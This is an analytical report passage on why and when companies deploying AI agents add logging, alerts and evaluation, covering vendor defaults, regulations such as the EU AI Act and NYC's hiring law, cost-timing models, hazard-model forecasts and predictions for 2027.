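Deployers get some controls without outside pressure because suppliers build them in. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents records each run unless the programmer turns recording off, and LangChain's tracing product starts recording once the programmer changes a setting. A team using either can have detailed records from its first test. This may be why, in LangChain's survey, nearly all respondents with live agents had observability, while fewer than half scored live outputs.

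In VentureBeat's June survey, reported in *Wall Street is debating the AI buildout. Enterprises just answered*, 51% of companies monitored only the health of their live agents, through uptime, request traces and logs. Just 23% checked the quality of answers in real time.

Another possible reason, besides defaults, is that scoring requires somebody to decide what a good answer is. If inconvenience were the main obstacle, the evaluation tools that suppliers provide with their models should have closed much of the gap. In June these were the most common choice of main tool, but only 17% of companies relied on them, and another 17% had no dedicated tool. Use of OpenAI's tools jumped in August, which would support the convenience explanation if the samples were comparable. Even so, companies that have a tool don't necessarily use it to score live conversations.

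A fair test would compare similar companies whose toolkits differ only in whether tracing starts automatically. Multi-factor login is a rough parallel. Microsoft began switching it on by default for new business customers in 2019, and said in 2022 that organisations with these default settings had 80% fewer compromised accounts than its customers overall. Those organisations may differ in other ways, but they had the protection from the start, and it did not depend on a questionnaire.

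Defaults therefore probably explain much of the early logging, but much less of the missing evaluation. No supplier could have set the retailer's eligibility alert in advance, because suppliers didn't know the retailer's procedure. But a supplier could have refused to connect a tool that pays out money until the retailer named someone to receive alerts.

### Do governance tools put more projects into production?

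Suppliers also argue that controls speed up releases, which would give deployers a business reason to adopt them early. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* reports that companies using AI governance tools put more than 12 times as many AI projects into production as those that don't, and that companies using evaluation tools put nearly six times as many into production. Databricks, which sells both kinds of tools, calls governance "the precondition" for using agents on a large scale.

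The data come from Databricks customers' use of its platform, mostly between November 2024 and October 2025. Actual usage is better evidence than managers' opinions of their own controls. But the customers range from startups to some of the world's largest companies. Databricks does not describe any adjustment for size, even though large companies have more projects and are more likely to buy governance tools.

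Company size alone could produce the whole result. Suppose there are 100 large companies with 22 live projects each and 900 small ones with one each, and that 90% of the large companies and 5% of the small ones use a governance tool that has no effect. The 135 users would then average 15 projects and the 865 non-users about 1.2, so users would have about 12 times as many.

Having many AI applications could also lead companies to buy governance tools. Databricks' governance product sets guardrails and limits how many requests an application may send. A company with one experiment hardly needs these controls, but it might buy them to restore order once it has 20 live applications. If so, companies are adding the tool after their projects are running, and the 12-fold difference is a sign of late adoption.

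The tools may still have some real benefit. A bank's risk committee, for example, may refuse to approve any agent that lacks controls, so buying the tool would allow projects to go ahead. Databricks could check whether each customer started using governance or evaluation tools before or after it first put an AI application into service. It can already chart the monthly use of each of its products, so it probably has both dates. They would also give the adoption lag, which none of the surveys has measured.

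## What legal requirements have changed

A law can forbid anyone to use an AI product until certain controls are in place, but few laws do this for ordinary products. The retailer's refund agent, for example, falls outside the categories that the main AI laws treat as high-risk. The best evidence on whether legal requirements lead companies to do safety work earlier therefore comes from narrower fields, such as medical devices and hiring software, and from older rules on data security.

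Requirements differ in when the work has to be ready.

| Kind of requirement | Example | When the work must be ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release gate | Clearance of a medical device | Before the first sale | It may test for the wrong thing |
| Duty after release | Keeping the logs of a high-risk AI system | From the first day of use | Nobody may inspect the work until something goes wrong |
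| Disclosure duty | Telling people that a company has lost their data | Once the company knows of the loss | A company that doesn't look has nothing to disclose |

Requirements that a product must meet before release should cause safety work to be done earliest, because the company earns nothing from the product until it meets them. But they bring forward only the work they cover, and only if somebody checks that they have been met.

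### Medical devices and a gate that tests for similarity

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear most AI medical devices before anyone can sell them. Nearly all of them take a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The manufacturer does not have to test the device prospectively on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the older device may itself have had little clinical evidence behind it, so the lack of evidence can carry over from one product to the next.

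*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times. Of these recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. But the researchers estimate that only 3.4% of all the devices had a recall in their first year.

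Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty. That suggests stricter clearance requirements would have caught some faults before sale, though a later study suggests the link is weaker. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43, typically about 15 months after approval. They recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one, but devices that combine software with hardware also had far more recalls. After adjusting for this and other differences, the researchers estimated that one typical kind of device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% chance with one.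 The uncertainty ranges for those two estimates overlap almost completely.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a fault can lead to a recall only if somebody notices it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recall events. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too fast. They may also have more devices in use and more staff looking for faults.

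Manufacturers must report certain harms and malfunctions after release. Ren and colleagues searched for these reports in an FDA database and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and found none for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The search relied on matching names and may have missed some reports, but the reporting system clearly doesn't give public warning of every serious fault. Among recalled devices that did have reports, the most common problem was that people had not used the device as the manufacturer expected, which a test before sale could easily miss.

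Manufacturers cannot skip FDA review, so they do earlier the work that it requires. The effect of review on other work is less clear. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, about half of AI devices had a reported clinical performance study at approval, and only 2% of those studies were randomised trials.

### New York City's hiring law and a gate without a gatekeeper

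New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test those tools for race and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tools. The law forbids using a tool without a recent audit, so on paper it requires testing before use as well as disclosure. Unlike the FDA, the city does not approve products in advance.

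For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the required documents in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, the students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The results were similar for the 267 of these employers with openings in the city, with 14 reports and 12 notices.

Some of the 95% of employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one of them needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails said that it didn't apply to them. Others may have used no such tool, or sent their notices by email. The study calls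 this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

Some employers probably had an audit done and withheld the results. In a companion study, auditors said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. The law sets no limit on bias, but a bad published result could help someone sue for discrimination under other laws. The researchers calculated that ignoring the city's law would cost at most $547,500 a year in fines, and a discrimination case could cost much more. The published results fit this explanation. Audits report an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from one group with how often it selects people from the most favoured group. A ratio below 0.8 commonly raises suspicion of discrimination. Auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level, but only 9 of the 386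 published ratios did.

Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the state comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The responsible city department relied on complaints, yet three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

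The law did change some employers' behaviour. One told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York but used them elsewhere, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that others also avoided the tools. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because no law requires employers to publish data on bias among the human reviewers who read the applications instead.

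### Bank models and an adoption lag of zero

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It covers the quantitative models that banks use for tasks such as approving loans and valuing assets. Before a bank first uses a model, people who did not build it and have no stake in it should test whether it works. If they find serious deficiencies, the bank should either not use the model or use it only under tight constraints. Under the guidance, monitoring "begins when a model is first implemented in production systems".

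The guidance also addresses two problems that delay monitoring elsewhere. If the data needed for a proper test don't exist yet, the bank may go ahead, but it should record the gap, tell the model's users and add other controls in the meantime. The people who test models should have explicit authority to challenge developers and a superior with enough standing to get problems fixed, both of which responsible-AI volunteers at technology companies have lacked.

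In April 2026 the regulators replaced this document with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps most of the principles but is more flexible. Testing "generally" comes before first use, but an urgent business need can justify using a model earlier, with limits or closer monitoring. The guidance says that it contains no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

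The more important change for AI agents is a footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks therefore have detailed official advice on testing and monitoring a credit-scoring model, but only a general reminder to choose suitable controls for an agent that talks to customers and moves their money. The exclusion is defensible because rules written for statistical models might fit agents badly, but it leaves banks with the least guidance on the least familiar systems.

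The gap may not last. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents. In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reported that supervisors were paying closer attention, citing people who knew of private discussions.

The effect of the 2011 guidance is hard to judge because nobody seems to have compared when banks began monitoring their models with when similar unregulated companies did.

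### What breach-disclosure laws achieved

Disclosure duties have a longer record. In 2003, American states began requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been lost or stolen, and every state now has such a law. Companies that fear embarrassment may protect data better as a result, and people who are warned can watch their accounts or block new credit in their name.

States adopted data breach disclosure laws in different years, so *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. Using complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, the paper estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most 35% of the identity thefts with a known cause, so the fall in all identity theft would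 be about 2%. An earlier version of the study, with data only to 2006, found no statistically significant effect.

Even the later estimate doesn't show that companies improved their security, because identity theft would also fall if companies lost just as much data but their customers reacted faster. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether the laws work "far from settled". The average may also hide large differences between states. Kesari points out in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that some states require companies to inform regulators as well as customers, and that states differ in how they enforce the laws and in how likely harm must be before a company has to tell anyone.

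A similar duty to disclose AI failures would raise b in the timing rule, because a deployer would bear more of the harm it causes. But the duty would begin only when the deployer learned of the failure, and the retailer took 59 days to learn of its agent's improper refunds. Disclosure therefore works best alongside a duty to keep and examine records.

### Security spending under pressure

Even if a law makes firms act earlier, they may do the work less well than firms that choose to do it. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector*, tested this with data on American healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009. They modelled how investments made before and after a security failure were related to the rate of failures over time. Besides the lower failure rate that Weir and colleagues noted, investing before a failure was more cost-effective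 than investing after one. But the benefit of early investment was smaller when organisations invested under external pressure.

One explanation is that organisations acting voluntarily spend the money on their own weakest points, while those acting under pressure buy whatever the rule covers. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), who also studied American hospitals, distinguish substantive from symbolic adoption of security practices and argue that symbolic adopters get less from their spending. Another possibility is that organisations that wait for pressure are less competent to begin with, and would get worse results from the same equipment even if they bought it voluntarily.

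Under either explanation, legally required safety work can still be useful. A hospital that would otherwise have done nothing may gain even from a mediocre control. But the finding implies that a law can lead organizations to adopt controls sooner without reducing harm by as much as the earlier date suggests. For example, a retailer required to "monitor its AI" could comply with a dashboard of response times, which would do little to reduce harm.

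### The EU AI Act's duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act sets requirements that must be met before an AI system is released and imposes duties after release. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) explains that the Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

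Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it operates. If the system appears dangerous, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the developer. The deployer must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The retailer could have had similar controls ready on 2 March: a log, a named owner and a way to stop the agent.

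Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, following a written plan. The plan is part of the technical documentation, which the developer must complete before selling the system, so the developer has to decide what to monitor before release. This addresses the specification problem more directly than any other requirement in this section.

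Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

| Type of system or duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
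| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Although Article 72 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, it covers only high-risk systems. The provisions that define those systems now start on the later dates, so in practice Article 72 cannot apply until then either.

The European Union's official reason for the delay is that the technical standards telling developers how to meet the AI Act's general requirements were not ready, and several countries had not set up the authorities that would supervise companies. It concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. Digital-rights groups and other critics argued that the delay leaves people without protection from systems already making decisions about them and rewards companies that had not prepared.

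The official reason for the delay is more convincing for developers than for deployers. A developer can't easily show that a hiring system is accurate enough until someone defines how accurate it must be. A deployer can keep logs for six months and name the person who oversees the system without a European standard. However, Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor a system according to the developer's instructions, which may not exist until the developer has to write them. Lawmakers could have let the simplest duties start on time, but they delayed the whole group.

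Another provision may encourage companies to release products before the new requirements take effect. If a high-risk system of a given type and model is lawfully on the market before the new date, the company can keep selling that type and model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. A developer that expects to finish in early 2028 therefore has a reason to launch in November 2027 instead. The advantage may be short-lived for AI products because their makers change them often, though lawyers will disagree about which changes are significant.

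The amendments also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties apply. Developers can therefore fit the plan to their product, but some will measure only what is easy to measure.

### Colorado's replaced law

In May 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing or healthcare. It would have required the deployers it covered to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme, assess each system's likely impact before using it and every year afterwards, and review each system annually for discrimination. These requirements would have been the closest thing in American law to a general duty to monitor.

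The original law never took effect, because the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026 and then replaced it in May 2026. The new law drops the general duty of care, the risk-management programme, the impact assessments and the annual reviews. From January 2027, deployers will mainly have to tell people when automated technology plays a part in such a decision and explain unfavourable results. They must also let people correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider.

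The right to reconsideration could still help a deployer find faults. If 20 people successfully challenge the same kind of refusal in a month, the company learns of a fault it might not have found in its logs. But it learns this only after the harm, and only if people complain and somebody counts the complaints.

Lawmakers in both Colorado and the EU kept disclosure duties but dropped or postponed the duties to assess and monitor. This is unsurprising, since a notice costs little and needs no technical standard. Neither law would have required the retailer to detect its improper refunds, and at most it would have to tell its European customers that they were talking to a machine.

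Three other state laws have attracted more attention but affect few deployers. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. They require large developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They do not apply to a company that only rents such a model for customer service.

### How an uncertain deadline changes the timing rule

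A legal deadline adds a cost to waiting, because a firm that isn't ready may have to pay a fine or withdraw its product. Call this loss F, after allowing for the chance that nobody enforces the law. If the date may move, the firm should multiply F by r, the probability that it holds. Missing standards add a cost on the other side, because a firm that builds monitoring now may have to redo part of it when the final rules arrive. Let w be the share of the work it expects to redo. Both costs arise only if the product survives, so the firm should build now if

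c + s·w·c < s·k·c + b·p·L + s·r·F

In the startup example, building now costs $60,000 and waiting costs $37,000 without any law. The table shows how large F has to be before the law changes the decision.

| Chance that the date holds (r) | F needed if no work has to be redone | F needed if a third of the work has to be redone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about $77,000 | about $97,000 |
| 50% | about $153,000 | about $193,000 |
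| 25% | about $307,000 | about $387,000 |

If a compliance deadline has a 50% chance of being postponed, the penalty for missing it must double to have the same effect as it would if the date were certain. Weak enforcement raises the required penalty further. If an unready firm also has a one in twenty chance of being fined, the fine must exceed $3 million.

For the established company in the earlier example, building now was cheaper than waiting even without a law. With standards missing, building now becomes more expensive if the company expects to redo more than about 57% of the work. The timing rule therefore gives some support to the official argument for the EU's delay, but only for work whose form depends on the standards. Logs, an off switch and an alert on the most dangerous action would hardly change, so w is close to zero for them.

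The rule compares building now with building after the deadline, but a firm can also start just in time. A company that needed four months to prepare its hiring tool for the original deadline of 2 August 2026 had to begin in early April. EU negotiators didn't reach their compromise on the delay until May, and the final text appeared on 24 July, nine days before that deadline. A company that started on time therefore had its controls 16 months before the law required them. Its customers may have benefited, but it had spent money that a competitor expecting the delay had not.

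Companies that remember the earlier delay may trust the new date less. The final text does remove one source of doubt. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the readiness of standards, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that lawmakers replaced this mechanism with fixed dates. A company can now count back from December 2027 to decide when to start work. It still has to judge whether lawmakers will move the date again, which is most likely if the standards are late a second time.

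### Whether companies stopped preparing

Nobody seems to have measured whether companies paused their work when the EU moved its dates. On the day the change took effect, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) advised organisations not to treat the extension as a reason to delay, because the underlying duties are the same and take considerable time to prepare for. This suggests that the law firm expected some clients to be tempted to delay, though the firm also sells help with compliance.

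At least one company, TVS, prepared before any of the AI Act's high-risk duties applied. It followed ISO/IEC 42001 partly because the Act was coming, though one company's example is only weak evidence of what others did.

New York City's hiring law gives a rough idea of what companies do with extra time to comply. The city passed it in late 2021 and postponed it twice, so employers had about a year and a half to arrange an audit. *Null Compliance* found reports from only 14 employers a month after the law took effect. Many others may not have been covered by the law, and some were still looking for an auditor when there were very few. But the postponements did not lead a large number of employers to publish audits by the day the law took effect.

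Researchers could settle the matter for the EU by asking the same companies, in 2026 and again in late 2027, which of the Article 26 controls they had working and since when. They would also need to survey companies that sell only outside Europe. Coding tools and customers' demands are also changing how early firms build monitoring, so without that comparison, a rise in working controls among European deployers would not show that the law had caused it.

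## Forecasting when a deployer will add monitoring

A rise in monitoring among European deployers could have several causes, because each of the four explanations for late monitoring suggests a different remedy.

| If monitoring is late because | The lag should shorten when | Evidence that would count against this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The product may not survive | Its odds of survival improve, for example after a year of steady sales | Makers of established products launch without monitoring too |
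| Managers underestimate the cost of adding it later | Retrofitting becomes dearer and managers know it | Firms are just as late with controls they know are hard to add later |
| Outsiders bear the harm | The firm has to pay for more of it | Firms are just as late to watch for their own losses |
| It is hard to specify and nobody owns it | A named person has the job and the tools are ready | Firms with an owner and good tools still wait |

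Explanations of why firms add monitoring late lead to the most different forecasts when tools make it cheaper to add later. A firm that delays because its product may fail would then wait longer, since it loses less by waiting, while one that delays because nobody knows how to set up the alerts would start sooner.

A change in liability can also test why retailers don't monitor an agent's refund decisions. If a court makes retailers compensate customers whose refunds an agent wrongly refuses, those that ignored the refusals because customers bore the loss should start monitoring them within months. Where monitoring was missing because nobody was responsible for it, little will happen until the company assigns it to someone.

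### A monthly chance of adoption

A hazard model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive, can turn these ideas into dates. Each month, a deployer without monitoring has some chance of adopting it. If that chance is always h, the share of deployers still without monitoring after t months is

(1 − h)^t

and half of them will have it after ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h) months.

| Monthly chance | Still without monitoring after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | Median wait |
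|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 89% | 79% | 69 months |
| 5% | 74% | 54% | 29% | about 14 months |
| 15% | 38% | 14% | 2% | about 4 months |

Waiting times vary widely around the median. If each deployer without monitoring has a 5% chance of adding it each month, about a quarter will do so within six months, and more than a quarter will still have none after two years.

A deployer is more likely to add monitoring after events such as a first large customer, an incident or a binding deadline. Suppose a startup has a 5% chance of adding it each month until it signs a large customer at the end of month six, and a 15% chance each month after that. Signing the customer shortens the median wait to between eight and nine months, and 28% of such startups still have no monitoring after a year. If the customer's influence lasts only three months and the chance then returns to 5%, the median is the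 same, but 39% have no monitoring after a year.

Deployers also differ in how likely they are to add monitoring. Suppose half of them have a 15% chance of adding it each month and the other half have a 1% chance. In the first month, 8% add it. A year later, most of the quick ones have done so, and only about 3% of the remaining deployers add it each month, even though each deployer's own chance hasn't changed. A deployer whose agent has run unmonitored for two years is therefore probably one of the slow ones, so being overdue doesn't make it likely to add monitoring soon.

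### What similar decisions suggest

Nobody seems to have fitted such a model to AI monitoring, but economists have fitted one to the installation of security updates. *Upgraded software and embedded improvements* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2023) tracked the web-server software of more than 150,000 medium-sized and large American organisations from 2000 to 2018. In 76% of cases, an organisation whose software had a severe known flaw did not install the free fix within six months.

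The researchers used a Cox model, which estimates how much each event multiplies an organisation's monthly chance of updating, without assuming that the chance is otherwise constant. At first, organisations with severe flaws seemed 16% less likely than others to update in a given month, because organisations that rarely update also accumulate flaws. When the researchers compared each organisation only with itself at other times, a severe flaw raised the monthly chance by 24% for three months after its disclosure, and the effect then largely disappeared. Having a small, easy update available raised the chance by 97%, though partly because an organisation that is already up to date has less to install.

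A 24% increase would raise a 5% monthly chance to 6.2%, which is a weak response to a severe flaw. Most of the variation came from lasting differences between organisations, which their size, location and industry didn't explain. These results better fit the view that safety work depends on easy tools and being part of someone's routine than the view that firms respond to danger. Installing an update is much simpler than deciding what an AI agent must never do, so lags for AI monitoring may well be longer.

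The closest evidence on named owners concerns chief risk officers, though their job of overseeing all of a company's risks is very different from reading an AI agent's alerts. Pagach and Warr (2008), in *The Characteristics of Firms that Hire Chief Risk Officers*, fitted a Cox model to 138 appointments at listed American companies between 1992 and 2005. Large companies, indebted companies, financial firms and utilities were more likely to appoint one. Companies that spent heavily on research or had recently grown fast were less likely to, which is discouraging because many firms that launch AI agents fit that description. Companies whose chief executives' pay rewarded risk-taking were also more likely to appoint one, perhaps because their boards wanted a check on them.

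Other studies measure adoption rates without fitting a full model. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined a free setting that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, introduced in July 2025. The setting delays automatic updates to outside components for a few days, which gives others time to spot malicious updates. In ten months, 135 of 1,462 popular projects switched it on, or about 1% a month. At that rate, it would have taken nearly six years for half the projects to do so. Of the 75 projects that switched it on purely for security, 43 were responding to a warning from a code-checking tool. Adoption was fastest in March and April 2026, around the time of an attack on axios, a widely used component, but the researchers could not tell how much of the increase the attack caused. GitHub later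 made a three-day delay the default.

The 5% in the example also matches a real estimate. Al Rashid's *A Mere Five Percent of Vulnerable Enterprises Fix Their Issues Every Month* reports that rate for 140 software flaws at 101,201 organisations, using data from the security-ratings company Bitsight. The method described suits a monthly chance of fixing a flaw that falls over time better than a constant one, so 5% is a rough average. Of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had warned about, organisations fixed 55% unusually fast, compared with 12% of the others. But CISA warns about the worst flaws, which many organisations might have fixed quickly anyway.

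CISA also keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. The Record reports a median repair time of 174 days for these flaws, 3.5 times faster than for others. That is equivalent to a monthly chance of repair of about 11%, compared with about 3% for other flaws.

Federal agencies have had to fix the listed flaws by set dates. Bitsight (2024) found them 63% more likely to meet those dates than organisations without that obligation. On average, organisations fixed only 40% of the flaws in time. These figures suggest that a binding deadline helps, but much less than a lawmaker might hope. According to Tenable, a security company, CISA changed the system in June 2026 so that deadlines depend on the risk, so the older figures may no longer apply.

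### Forecasts for four deployers

The forecasts below are judgements about an agent that first goes live on 1 January 2027. Here, monitoring starts with the first working alert on the agent's behaviour. LangChain's survey, in which 45% of respondents scored live outputs, gives a rough anchor. If 10% had done so from launch and 3% of those not yet doing so had started each month, the share would have taken about 16 months to reach 45%.

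| Deployer | Ready at launch | Monthly chance afterwards | Half have monitoring by | Three-quarters by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-stage startup whose product survives | 10% | 5% | December 2027 | January 2029 |
| Software firm selling to large companies | 30% | 10% | April 2027 | October 2027 |
| Bank or hospital | 40% | 6% | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| Large firm whose staff build their own agents | 5% | 2% | August 2029 | mid-2032 |

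Any of these monthly chances could be wrong by a factor of two. Half the startups would have monitoring by June 2027 if the chance were 10% a month, or by December 2028 if it were 2.5%.

A seed-stage startup will probably have logs from the first day, because its toolkit records them, and a way to switch the agent off by hand. It will most likely add more when it signs its first large customer. It then adds an alert on the most dangerous action and, some months later, starts scoring live replies. Automatic stopping comes last, if at all. Many of these products will shut down before then. If 5% of them shut down each month and 5% of the rest added monitoring, only about half would ever have it.

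**The software firm** faces the same demands earlier, since its first sale may depend on a security questionnaire. It will likely have logs, permission limits and an off switch at launch. It then adds an alert on behaviour, often in time for an auditor's first visit. It probably won't score live replies until a customer complains about quality.

A bank or hospital is likely to launch later than other deployers but with more controls in place. It usually adds them because an internal committee must approve the agent or a supervisor has asked about it. It starts with human approval and narrow permissions, then adds logs and alerts. Live scoring follows when the organisation wants to stop checking every case by hand.

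However, regulation doesn't guarantee good routines. *Software Vulnerability Management*, a summary from the American economics institute NBER, reports that in the study of web servers, financial organisations did about three percentage points worse than others at keeping their software up to date, and healthcare organisations about two points better. A hospital that buys a finished tool may also assume that the vendor is monitoring it.

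**A large firm whose staff build their own agents** is likely to take the longest to add monitoring, because nobody may know that a particular agent exists. An incident or just a bill could prompt the firm to start. *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability* (Dubie, 2026) reports that 55% of organisations in Splunk's survey could not accurately control what they spend on AI. The firm is therefore likely to begin with an inventory of its agents and spending limits, then set permissions and logging centrally. It will add alerts last, mostly for agents that handle money or personal data.

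Many staff-built agents will be out of use before the dates in the table. A firm could easily add monitoring sooner than forecast by requiring employees to build agents on one platform where logging and basic alerts are on by default. Thousands of agents would then gain monitoring on the same day, much as GitHub's new default applied to projects whose owners had never changed the setting.

### What could upset the forecasts

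AI coding tools are the largest uncertainty. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Proposed code changes per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from no effect. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, so age may not be the reason for the difference.

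The study suggests that retrofitting safety controls will become cheap sooner for a startup with new code than for a bank with decades-old systems, although it did not measure the cost.

Some firms could wait longer to add monitoring if they expect retrofitting to get cheaper. Under the timing rule, even the established company should wait if it expects better tools to cut the cost by more than about 7%. An exception is the $5,000 alert on the most dangerous action, which is worth building now even if it would cost almost nothing next year.

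A deployer that uses coding tools still has to pay to run its monitoring. *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026), by Grafana Labs, which sells observability software, reports that 78% of 300 surveyed IT leaders had increased their observability spending in the past year. Their reasons included AI-assisted development, which had created more to monitor.

Releases could also become too frequent for people to check properly. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is reassuring, although that measure misses many faults.

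Review is even less common when one person runs many coding agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source code from AI developers and found that other people reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from such contributors, compared with about half in early 2024. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes people wrote with AI received no explicit review, but suggests many may have been easy tasks.

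A hazard model counts a deployer as monitored from the day it adopts monitoring, but a careless code change can later disable an alert without anyone noticing. If the retailer's engineers renamed the eligibility check, the July alert might stop working or go off for every refund. With faster coding, a deployer could add its first alert sooner but also be more likely to break it later. The retailer could catch such failures by submitting a faulty test refund every week and confirming that the alert reaches the right employee.

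Deployers may widen an AI product's permissions faster than they add monitoring. Wider permissions, such as the ability to move money or delete a database, raise the possible loss from an incident, which should lead deployers to add monitoring sooner. But the web-server study suggests that firms respond to greater danger only weakly and briefly.

Some firms are also using agents for part of the monitoring. Pogorelec reports that 62% of IT professionals in Splunk's survey used agents to diagnose outages. In Grafana Labs' survey, 52% of the leaders were comfortable letting AI fix incidents entirely on its own. If an agent answers the alerts, a company can appear to have working monitoring even though no employee knows what is going wrong.

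Further legal delay would matter mainly to banks, hospitals and other organisations with high-risk systems in Europe. Suppose a deadline a year away raises a bank's monthly chance of adding monitoring by 60%, roughly the advantage federal agencies had in meeting their deadlines. Among banks with no monitoring at the start of that year, 30% would still have none at the end, compared with 48% without the deadline.

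### Predictions to check by the end of 2027

The following predictions are also judgements, and the probabilities show how confident a reader should be in each.

| Prediction for 31 December 2027 | Probability | Latest figure | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In LangChain's most recent survey, between 50% and 65% of respondents with agents in production score live outputs | 65% | 45% in late 2025 | The same question, put to a similar group |
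| In Splunk's 2027 survey, at least 40% of respondents cannot measure the quality of their agents' output | 75% | 56% in 2026 | The same question, with its exact wording |
| The EU's duties for deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems took effect on 2 December 2027, without another postponement | 75% | Law in force, with that date | The EU's official journal |
| Of agents that went live between January and March 2027, fewer than half had an alert on their behaviour within six months | 75% | None | Launch and alert dates for each agent |

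The last prediction is the most useful because only it measures the adoption lag. It is also the least likely to be checked, since few survey respondents would know both dates. A company that hosts agents for its customers could take the dates from its own records, if it included agents that customers had since withdrawn. Leaving those out would make deployers look quicker to add monitoring than they are, because an agent that failed in its second month probably never had an alert.

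Tanaka and colleagues found an easier method for open-source projects. They used the version history of each project's settings file to find the day someone added the delay. Many companies keep similar histories of their agents' instructions and alert rules, so they could work out their own lag in an afternoon.
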